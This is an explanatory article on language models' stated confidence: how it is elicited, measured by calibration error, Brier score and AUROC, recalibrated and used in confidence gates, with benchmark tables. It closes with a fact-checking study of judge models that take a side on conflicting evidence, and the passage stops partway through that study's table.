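# Stated confidence in language models: how it relates to committing to a direction, and what a confidence threshold can enforce

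## What is a stated confidence, and when is it calibrated?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A user can ask it for an answer and for how likely that answer is to be correct. The probability or verbal grade it gives is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbal or verbalised confidence. Software increasingly acts on this confidence, such as by routing a help desk message without human review or opening a trading position. Whether software should rely on it in this way depends on how it relates to the truth of the answers, and several of the tools for measuring that relation come from meteorology.

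Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, gave language models newswire headlines about companies in the Nasdaq-100 index. The models had to answer UP or DOWN and add an integer from 0 to 100, and the prompt defined 50 as "completely uncertain". Under that prompt, an 80 plainly means that about 80 of every 100 calls given that number should come true. Without the definition of 50, the 80 might instead be on a scale where 0 means complete uncertainty, or it might measure the tone of the headlines or the expected size of the move. It might also measure how readily the model takes a side, which is different from the chance that the side is right.

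Whether a prediction is right depends on the event it is scored against. Singh and Rezaeimanesh scored the predicted directions against the stock's move between the open and the close of the next trading session, and in another part of the study against its move over five sessions. A stated confidence of 80 may be calibrated for one of these events but not the other.

Confidence scales also differ in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) examined typed decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list supplied by the calling program. One such model, Jev, rescales the probability of its top option so that blind guessing scores zero; with two options, a probability of 0.90 becomes a reported confidence of 0.80. Another, Laya, calculates its "confidence" from entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options. With two options, a Laya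 confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of about 0.97. A reported confidence of 0.80 may therefore mean a probability of 0.80, 0.90 or about 0.97, and the developer has to check the documentation to find out which.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

The direct way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model is shown a question with its own earlier answer and rates how likely that answer is to be correct, using one of ten classes from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The form of the request matters. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts asking for a single number, which lets a model focus on the answer it already prefers, with asking for probabilities over candidate answers that must sum to 1. For example, a model asked for the full set can give "up"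 80% only if the alternatives share the remaining 20%.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities a model computes rather than from what it writes about itself. Before each token, or piece of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) gives a method for multiple-choice questions, which is to label the options with single tokens such as A, B, C and D, stop just before the answer, and read the model's score z for each label. A softmax then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1 by dividing exp(z) for each label by the sum of exp(z) over all labels. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an illustrative output for classifying the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as Positive, Negative or Neutral. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for Neutral, −4.8219 for Positive and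 −5.6293 for Negative, or 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

Agreement between repeated samples can be measured without asking the model how confident it is or reading its token probabilities. Language models can sample their output at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If eight of ten runs return "up", the agreement is 80%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this takes one call per sample, while a stated confidence takes a single call. It adds that free-text answers are usually compared by meaning, since different words can express the same thing. But agreement measures stability, and a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. In Singh and Rezaeimanesh's data, all five samples agreed on 96 to 98% of the cases, so agreement hardly varied between cases.

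A model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the agreement among its sampled answers can differ. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites comparisons that favour each of the three, and shows that which one does best can depend on how they are measured, even for the same answers.

Which of them a developer can use depends on access. Companies commonly offer their models through an API, an interface that lets a program send a request and receive a reply. Anyone who can send text to a model can ask for a stated confidence or repeat the question, but token probabilities are available only if the provider returns them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model computes before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", and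 neither do GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. That appears to rule out token probabilities for all four. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still accept "none".

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability fields as ignored when a program calls Claude through OpenAI's software library. Each such request returns exactly one answer, so repeated samples take separate calls. Google's Gemini did return log-probabilities through the company's Vertex AI cloud service when Dong wrote. One developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that a newer Google interface lacks the fields, which is thin evidence but fits the pattern. So for several of the strongest models, a stated confidence is the only confidence a single call can return.

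### Calibration, worked on 100 answers

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it attaches a confidence c, the share c is correct, and if this holds at every level of c. Suppose a model answers 100 up-or-down questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
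| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 10 points |
| All | 100 | 64 | 64% | |

A reliability diagram plots such a table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, which means the model is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, with each group weighted by its share of the answers: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

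When confidences take many values, the analyst has to sort them into bins, and Brom points out that the result depends on the binning. Suppose a second model gives 60% confidence to fifty answers, of which 40 are right, and 80% to another fifty, of which 30 are right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.20. With a single bin, the average confidence and the success rate are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. Bins with few answers tend to overstate the error instead. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets exactly eight of ten answers right at 80% confidence only about 30% of the time, and every other outcome adds to the measured error.

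The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, without bins. Each answer's score is the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of these scores, and lower is better. Some papers, including Brom's, sum over all the options, which doubles the value when there are two. A correct answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. In the example, the 60% group adds up to 10 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.36 = 5.2, the 80% group to 30 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 14.0, and the 90% group to 24 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.1. The total is 24.3 for 100 answers, so the Brier score is 0.243.

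That figure mixes different faults, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Take a group with stated confidence p in which the share q of the answers is correct. Its average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the price of stating p when the truth is q. It disappears only at p = q, so an honest probability earns the best expected score, a property that statisticians call strictly proper. The term q(1 − q) remains even then, because some answers in the group are right and others wrong. Averaged over all groups, it equals s(1 − s) minus the average of (q − s)², where s is the overall success rate. The result is

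Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the weighted average of (p − q)², so a smaller value is better, despite the name. In the example it is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.025. Resolution is the weighted average of (q − s)², which measures how much the true success rate varies between confidence levels. Here it is 0.2 × 0.14² + 0.5 × 0.04² + 0.3 × 0.16² = 0.0124. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right overall, and is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.025 − 0.0124 + 0.2304 = 0.243, as before.

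A constant forecast of 64% would have earned a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term, which is better than the model's 0.243. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) says that a useful forecast's resolution should exceed its reliability term. The example model fails this test, although its confidence does carry information. It would pass if its 60 were read as 50, its 80 as 60 and its 90 as 80, which would reduce the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.218 without changing the resolution.

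With real data, the sum is exact only if the confidences within a bin hardly vary. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used ten bins of equal width, and stated confidences left a remainder of 0.003 to 0.006, about a quarter to a half the size of a resolution of 0.0124.

### Calibrated but useless, miscalibrated but useful

Confidence is useful for picking out the better answers if it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in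 1,020 of them and ties in 844, so the AUROC is (1,020 + 422) / 2,304, or about 0.63.

Suppose a model states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60 of 100 right. Its calibration error is zero, but its resolution is also zero because all the answers fall in one group, and its AUROC is 0.5. A threshold at or below 60% admits every answer and a higher one admits none, so the stated confidence cannot help anyone choose between answers. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that a constant forecast of this kind is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination.

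The opposite case is a model that attaches 95% to sixty answers, all of them right, and 90% to forty answers, all of them wrong. It is very poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. Yet its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 95% picks out exactly the correct answers. Its Brier score is 0.3255, against 0.24 for the model that always answers 60%, so a buyer who compared Brier scores alone would choose the model whose confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) notes that a lower Brier score does not guarantee better calibration either, because higher resolution can also lower the score.

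Singh and Rezaeimanesh found that their models' token probabilities for UP and DOWN were badly calibrated, bunching at around 97 to 98% with an ECE of about 0.47. They fitted one constant per model, a temperature, and divided the model's scores by it before converting them into probabilities. This reduced the ECE to between 0.03 and 0.04. The order of the predictions did not change, so a user who acted on the most confident tenth would have acted on the same predictions before and after. Any strictly increasing relabelling preserves the order, so it can repair calibration while leaving the AUROC and the resolution unchanged.

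Resolution and AUROC can still diverge, because resolution ignores whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. The model that was right on 40 of 50 answers at 60% and on 30 of 50 at 80% has a resolution of 0.01, close to that of the model in the table. Its confidence levels do separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones, but its AUROC is 0.38 because the less accurate answers have the higher confidence.

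All of these measures describe groups of answers. If a model says "up, 80" and the stock falls, that does not show the 80 was wrong, since a calibrated model misses one such call in five. In Brom's example, a system returns "billing, 0.97" for a customer's message, and the probability supports a claim about many decisions of this kind but none about that particular message. A low overall calibration error can also hide groups in which the model is poorly calibrated. Suppose a model attaches 80% to 100 calls and is right on 80, so it looks calibrated. If 60 of the calls concerned large companies and 54 of those were right, then only 26 of the 40 calls on small companies were right, or 65%.

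### From a number to a decision

A program that acts on a confidence must choose whether to commit to an answer, which means outputting it, or abstain, which means withholding it, for instance by passing the case to a person. A confidence gate is a rule that compares the confidence with a threshold to determine what the system may or must output. In Dong's example, a program accepts a classification only if the probability exceeds 90%.

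The coverage of such a gate is the share of cases on which the system commits, and its selective error is the error rate among those cases. Without a gate, the model in the table commits on all 100 answers and errs on 36%. A gate that admits answers at 80% or more has a coverage of 80% and a selective error of 26 in 80, or 32.5%. Raising the threshold to 90% cuts the coverage to 30% and the selective error to 20%. After the relabelling that repaired the calibration, the answers previously labelled 80% would be labelled 60%, so the same 80% gate would admit only the 30 answers previously labelled 90%.

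Resolution limits how much any gate of this kind can raise accuracy. Singh and Rezaeimanesh prove that the accuracy of the admitted answers can differ from the overall accuracy by at most √(resolution × (1 − coverage) / coverage). In the table, the limit at 30% coverage is 17 percentage points, and the gate gains 16. If resolution is zero, the limit is zero at every threshold.

Whether an answer takes a side is separate from whether the system commits to it. Directional answers, such as "up", "down", "supports" or "refutes", take a side, while non-directional answers, such as "neutral", "hold", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence", do not. "Neutral" is still an answer and can be right or wrong, whereas an abstention lowers coverage and adds nothing to the selective error. A neutral answer can also have very high confidence. In Dong's restaurant example, the 97.9% confidence is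 in Neutral, so a program that chose between Positive and Negative whenever confidence exceeded 90% would discard the high-confidence answer.

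## How is stated confidence measured, and how accurate is it?

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the developer asks for it. Using a different scale, or asking in a separate call, can change the number even when the answer stays the same. Published accuracy figures therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt and set of questions.

### One prompt in full

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured confidence separately from the answer. The model first answers a multiple-choice question in response to a prompt that doesn't mention confidence. A separate call then shows it the question, the options and, after the words "Your previous answer", the option it chose. The model has to pick one of ten classes "based on how likely the answer above is to be correct", without any reasoning or explanation.

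The ten classes are the same as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They run from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), with names such as "Really unlikely" and "Highly likely" for the others. The prompt includes a note that each class reflects the probability that the answer is correct, and the model replies with only the class name. For the analysis, Kumaran replaces each name with the midpoint of its range, from 0.05 to 0.95.

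Because each confidence class is scored at its midpoint, a model that always picks "Almost certain" and is always right still has a calibration error of 0.05. The top class also does not distinguish 91% from 99.9%, so a developer cannot set a threshold of 99% on this scale.

### Numbers, labels and missing replies

Kumaran also collected confidence as an integer from 0 to 100, in another call about the same answers. This scale is finer than the ten classes, but models may use very few of its values. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave a usable number for 296 of 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. Of those numbers, 292 were 100, although only about 60% of the answers were right. The AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, and any threshold would have admitted nearly every answer. With the ten classes, the same model reached an AUROC of 0.64 on the same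 benchmark.

The wording of the numeric prompt may have contributed. The number is meant to be the likelihood that the answer is correct, but the prompt defines 100 as "totally certain" and 70 as "moderately confident". Those phrases describe how sure the model is, and a model can be totally certain of a wrong answer.

Gemma 4 answered 49% of all 500 questions correctly, so it must have been right on only about a third of the 204 questions without a usable confidence number. An analysis that drops those 204 covers an easier set of questions than the system would face in use. Software that gates on stated confidence also needs a rule for answers without a usable number.

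Neither format is better in every case. Kumaran tested four models that answered without reasoning on two benchmarks. The ten classes had the higher AUROC in five of the eight combinations, and the integer did better in the other three, including both benchmarks for Qwen 3 235B. The formats also ranked the same answers differently. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.36 and 0.51 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 0.03 for Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro. Ties explain some of this disagreement, but the formats should agree much better if they both measure one stable estimate.

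### Timing, reasoning and what counts as correct

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for an answer and a numeric confidence in a single response. They used a separate model call to extract the number from the text and a fixed table to convert any verbal expressions of confidence into probabilities. The prompt also specified a penalty for wrong answers, but the size of the penalty hardly affected the models' stated confidence.

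Asking for the answer and the confidence in a single response takes one call, and the reasoning is still in the model's context when it writes the number. But the request may also change the answer. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues trained models on confidence labels alone, without any examples of self-checking. The models began to write longer responses that checked themselves when their confidence was low, and shorter ones when it was high. A request in a prompt may have much less effect than this training, but the result suggests that answering and stating a confidence are not independent for a model.

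Asking for confidence in a separate call protects the answer from such effects, but the model then judges the answer without the reasoning that led to it, unless the developer includes that reasoning. Kumaran included it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A developer can also ask for the confidence number before the answer. The number then describes how likely the model is to get the question right, because there is no answer yet to rate. When the model predicts whether a stock will go up or down, a "70" given before the choice describes how predictable the case looks, while a "70" after "up" describes the chance that the stock will rise. The early number also becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its answer.

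Reasoning improves calibration largely by raising accuracy. Kumaran tested Qwen 3 235B with and without reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning reduced the calibration error of the ten-class confidence from 0.31 to 0.05 and raised accuracy from 43% to 87%. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose only from 0.65 to 0.69, and on SimpleQA it fell from 0.56 to 0.54. A model that already states high confidence becomes better calibrated by getting more answers right, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes.

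The definition of a correct answer matters just as much. SimpleQA originally asks for free text, but the version in Kumaran's study offers four options. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives the example of a question asking who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Sugeno is correct, Tanaka is a deliberately similar decoy, and Golden Gate is not a person. In Kumaran's tests without reasoning, the similar decoy accounted for 76 to 84% of the wrong answers. For a model that can only rule out the implausible options, the right confidence may therefore be near 50% here, but close to zero if it has to produce the name itself.

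Free-text answers have to be graded, and both studies used another language model as the judge. Judges make mistakes that look like miscalibration. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and answers 80 correctly, but the judge wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct answers. The measured success rate is then 72%, and a calibrated model appears overconfident by 8 percentage points.

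### Findings from 2022 to 2024

Much of the early work measured confidence without asking the model to state a number. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it gave to the label "True" as the measure of its confidence. Large models were fairly well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. The method needs token probabilities, which several of the strongest models no longer return.

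In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to arithmetic problems (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*). The confidences were well calibrated on problems like those in training and moderately well calibrated on different ones. Later models can state a confidence without special training, so researchers moved from asking whether a model could learn to do this to asking how accurate its confidences are without that training.

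*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that models trained further on human ratings often stated confidences that were better calibrated than their raw token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) tested a wider range of tasks and found that models were overconfident, mostly stating confidences between 80% and 100% in multiples of five. Stronger models did better, but their stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers poorly.

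Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with mostly unadjusted token probabilities, and adjusting those probabilities changes the comparison. Since their study, overconfidence has nearly vanished for some models on easy questions, but it remains very large on very hard ones.

### Calibration on hard and easy questions

Wang and colleagues tested their ten models on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has questions at the limit of expert knowledge, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K has school arithmetic word problems. The figures are averages over all the penalty levels in the prompts.

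| Model | Mean confidence, Humanity's Last Exam | Calibration error, Humanity's Last Exam | Calibration error, GPQA Diamond | Calibration error, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
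| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 77% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 93% | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

None of these models is its maker's strongest current one, so the exact values may not carry over to newer systems. Small differences between rows also mean little. Wang and colleagues used 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam at each penalty level, so a success rate of 40% has a sampling error of about four percentage points.

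Models that differ widely in accuracy and stated confidence can have similar calibration errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error was 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.47 for GPT-5-nano. Gemini's mean confidence was 89%, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, it answered about 38% of the questions correctly. GPT-5-nano answered far fewer correctly but also stated much lower confidence.

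The Brier scores confirm that the models' stated confidence is inaccurate on this benchmark, ranging from 0.33 for GPT-5-nano to 0.79 for Gemma 3n. All ten models would have scored better by always stating their overall success rate, which never gives a Brier score worse than 0.25.

Kumaran reached a similar figure for Gemini 3 Flash using the ten classes, a separate call and a different sample of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The calibration error was 0.48 and the accuracy was 32%. This similarity suggests that the overconfidence on this benchmark is unlikely to be due to one particular prompt.

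Calibration differs between benchmarks mostly because stated confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence was 99% on GSM8K, 94% on GPQA Diamond and 89% on Humanity's Last Exam. From GSM8K to Humanity's Last Exam, its confidence fell by ten points, while its accuracy fell by about sixty.

When questions are hard, average confidence also has more room to be too high than too low. If a model is right on 10% of the questions, its average confidence can be at most 10 points too low but up to 90 points too high. The reverse is true for easy questions. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% and was right on about 97% of the questions, so its calibration error of 0.16 there is underconfidence.

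The way people build hard benchmarks adds to the effect. Humanity's Last Exam largely excludes questions that leading models of the time could answer. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence to 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. On a benchmark made from those 200 questions, it would have 80% confidence and zero accuracy. A newer model that makes some of the same mistakes would show part of this apparent overconfidence.

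The overconfidence still matters, because someone who asks the model questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam will get confidence numbers that are far too high. But the calibration error on that exam is little help in predicting the error on routine support tickets, as is the error on GSM8K for market forecasts.

### How well does the number rank answers?

Discrimination varies much less between tests than calibration does. With the ten classes, Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of 0.01 on MMLU-Pro and 0.48 on Humanity's Last Exam, but its AUROC only fell from 0.68 to 0.62. AUROC compares the confidence given to right and wrong answers and does not depend on the number of each, so a harder test does not automatically lower it.

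For models that answer without reasoning, Kumaran compared the stated confidences with token-probability confidence on the same benchmarks. These are the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Benchmark | Model | Stated, ten classes | Stated, 0 to 100 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
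| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Token probabilities did better in every row, and several of the stated confidences were barely better than chance. Kumaran also fitted statistical models that predicted correctness from all three confidences. Typically, only about 2% of the explained variation came from the stated confidences and was not already covered by token probabilities.

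Token probabilities also had lower calibration errors, between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for stated confidences. This comparison favours token probabilities, because Kumaran used labelled questions to adjust them but not the stated confidences. The adjustment hardly affects the ranking, so it has little effect on the AUROCs.

Results differ for reasoning models, where stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probabilities in four of the seven combinations of model and benchmark that Kumaran could compare. For Gemini 3 Flash, token probabilities scored higher on SimpleQA (0.69 against 0.64) and MMLU-Pro, while stated confidence scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam (0.62 against 0.55). The gap in favor of stated confidence was wide for Qwen 3 235B on MMLU-Pro (about 0.70 against 0.54).

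This is probably because a reasoning model has mostly settled on an answer by the time it writes it, so the answer token gets a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asking for the current answer and reading the probabilities there. On the hard questions of another benchmark, SuperGPQA, Gemini had often not settled on an option by that point, and the AUROC was about 0.52. Reading the probabilities after the full reasoning raised it to 0.58, still below the 0.63 for stated confidence.

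So for a reasoning model, stated confidence may be the better of the two measures, even when both are available. Its performance is still modest, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.78 across four reasoning models and four benchmarks. The highest value was for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Pro.

### Recalibration after the fact

A developer who has labelled examples can correct the confidence numbers without changing the model. One way to correct token probabilities is temperature scaling, which Singh and Rezaeimanesh used. It divides the model's scores by a constant T, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Kumaran chose the T that gave the smallest calibration error on a separate set of questions from the same benchmark.

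For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, T was 4.1. If the chosen option scores 5 points above each of the three others, its probability without scaling is 1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98%. Dividing the scores by 4.1 reduces the lead to 1.22 points and the probability to 1 / (1 + 3e⁻¹·²²), or about 53%. On new questions, the scaled probabilities had a calibration error of 0.02.

Stated confidence has no such scores, but a developer could convert the stated number into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and divide those by T. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so a stated 100 stays at 100 for every T. Dividing by T would therefore have left 292 of Gemma 4's 296 stated numbers on MMLU-Pro unchanged.

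Isotonic regression handles stated numbers better. It replaces each confidence level with the success rate observed at that level, on the condition that a higher level never gets a lower value. Where the data break the condition, it merges neighbouring levels. Take 100 labelled answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Success rate | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
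| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 66% |
| 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 80% |

Answers given with 90% confidence are correct less often than those given with 80%, so the method pools the two levels. Together they contain 33 correct answers out of 50, or 66%. The calibration error on these 100 answers drops from 0.19 to zero, but the same answers determined the new values, so fresh answers are needed to test whether the correction works. *Causal Evidence* applied isotonic regression to stated confidence as a check on its main analysis, which used the raw numbers.

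Recalibration cannot make a confidence score much better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, where there were no fixed answer options to scale, so he fitted an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) to a score based on the probabilities of the generated text. The recalibrated score had a calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.48 for the model's stated confidence. But its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so it hardly separated correct answers from wrong ones.

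Improving the ranking requires new information or a change to the model. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues trained two small, older models to state better confidences. They drew ten answers to each question and rewarded the model for stating a confidence close to a target based on the share of correct answers, adjusted for how widely the wrong ones varied. For Mistral-7B, calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.73, while accuracy stayed near 70%.

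Oddly, the adjustment sets the target at 0.25 when all ten answers repeat the same mistake, even though the success rate is zero. Training Mistral on the unadjusted share of correct answers already raised its AUROC to 0.70, so most of the improvement in ranking did not depend on the adjustment.

Recalibration also needs enough labelled cases. In the table above, 24 of the 30 answers at 100% were correct, but with so few answers the true success rate could plausibly be from about 65 to 95%. A scale with many rarely used levels needs more data. In market forecasting, the labels arrive only when the forecast period ends, and by then conditions may have changed.

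The labelled cases must also resemble the ones to come. Gemma 3 needed a higher temperature on MMLU-Pro (7.4) than on SimpleQA (5.1), while Gemma 4 needed a lower one (4.5 versus 7.8). Good calibration on one set of questions also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. In Wang and colleagues' data, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidences on GPQA Diamond were off by 6 points on average. Recalibrating on those questions would barely change the numbers, and on Humanity's Last Exam they would still be about 50 points too high.

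## Does high confidence mean that the evidence supports a direction?

When a model may answer "neutral", its stated confidence can refer to that answer or to the more likely direction. Suppose a model gives a stock a 15% chance of rising in the next session, a 75% chance of staying flat and a 10% chance of falling. Its confidence in its answer, "neutral", is 75%, but its confidence in the more likely direction, "up", is 15%.

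Confusing the two can lead to bad decisions. A must-commit rule requires a directional answer whenever confidence reaches a threshold, say 70%. If the software compares the 75% with that threshold, the system has to output "up", although the model's stated probability of a rise is only 15%. A second stock might have 60% for "up", 30% for "flat" and 10% for "down". The rule doesn't apply to it because none of these reaches 70%, even though the stated probability of a rise is four times that of the first stock.

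### Three objects of confidence

Confidence in a direction is the probability of one side, such as "up". The forecast gives "up" a 15% chance across all sessions, but 60% (15 in 25) across only the sessions in which the stock moves. A prompt that allows only UP or DOWN, like the one Singh and Rezaeimanesh used, may therefore produce a number near 60 even when the model assigns most of the probability to a flat session.

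Confidence in the chosen label is the probability that the label is right, even if that label is "neutral". It depends on where the boundaries between labels are set. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) describes a common convention in which a daily return between −1% and 1% counts as neutral. If that band were twice as wide, a model with the same view of the stock should state a higher confidence in "neutral".

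Confidence in the quality of the analysis is confidence that the probabilities are well founded. Someone who has examined a coin closely can be nearly certain that it is fair and still give heads only a 50% chance. A model that has read all of a company's filings may be 95% sure that 15%, 75% and 10% are the right probabilities, while another might arrive at the same numbers from a headline. The 95% is a reason to trust the first model's forecast, which is still that the stock will probably stay flat.

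The question "How confident are you?" doesn't specify whether the model should report its confidence in the chosen label, its confidence in a direction, or the quality of its analysis. Asking for the probability of every label provides the first two. The largest probability is the confidence in the chosen label, and the larger of the probabilities for "up" and "down" is the confidence in a direction. The quality of the analysis needs a separate question.

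"Neutral" is also ambiguous, since it may be a forecast of a small return, a description of the evidence, or advice to hold. If a court is about to rule on a company's main patent, a model might reasonably give 45% to "up", 10% to "flat" and 45% to "down". "Conflicting" would then describe the evidence well, but "flat" would be a poor forecast.

### Judges that take a side on mixed evidence

Fact checking is a good test of whether confidence reflects the evidence, because some datasets have labels for evidence that doesn't settle a claim. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models a claim, evidence, and four possible verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

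The main sample has 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The dataset labels 150 of them as having conflicting evidence and 35 as lacking evidence. The other 100 have one-sided evidence, which supports 50 of the claims and refutes 50. The judges received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so they could not miss one side because of a failed search.

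Xu built a second sample, VitaminC-Mixed, of 100 claims with conflicting evidence. Each claim has one supporting and one refuting sentence, taken from versions of a Wikipedia article before and after an edit. Some of these conflicts may be ordinary updates, where following the newer sentence would be correct, so the AVeriTeC results are better evidence.

One AVeriTeC claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The majority vote of a panel of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, was that the evidence refutes the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting.

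The panel took a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Xu then tested four newer models individually:

| Judge | Conflicting, AVeriTeC | Same, neutral wording | Not enough evidence, AVeriTeC | Conflicting, VitaminC-Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | – | 17.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 38.0% |
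| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% | 24.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% | 36.0% |

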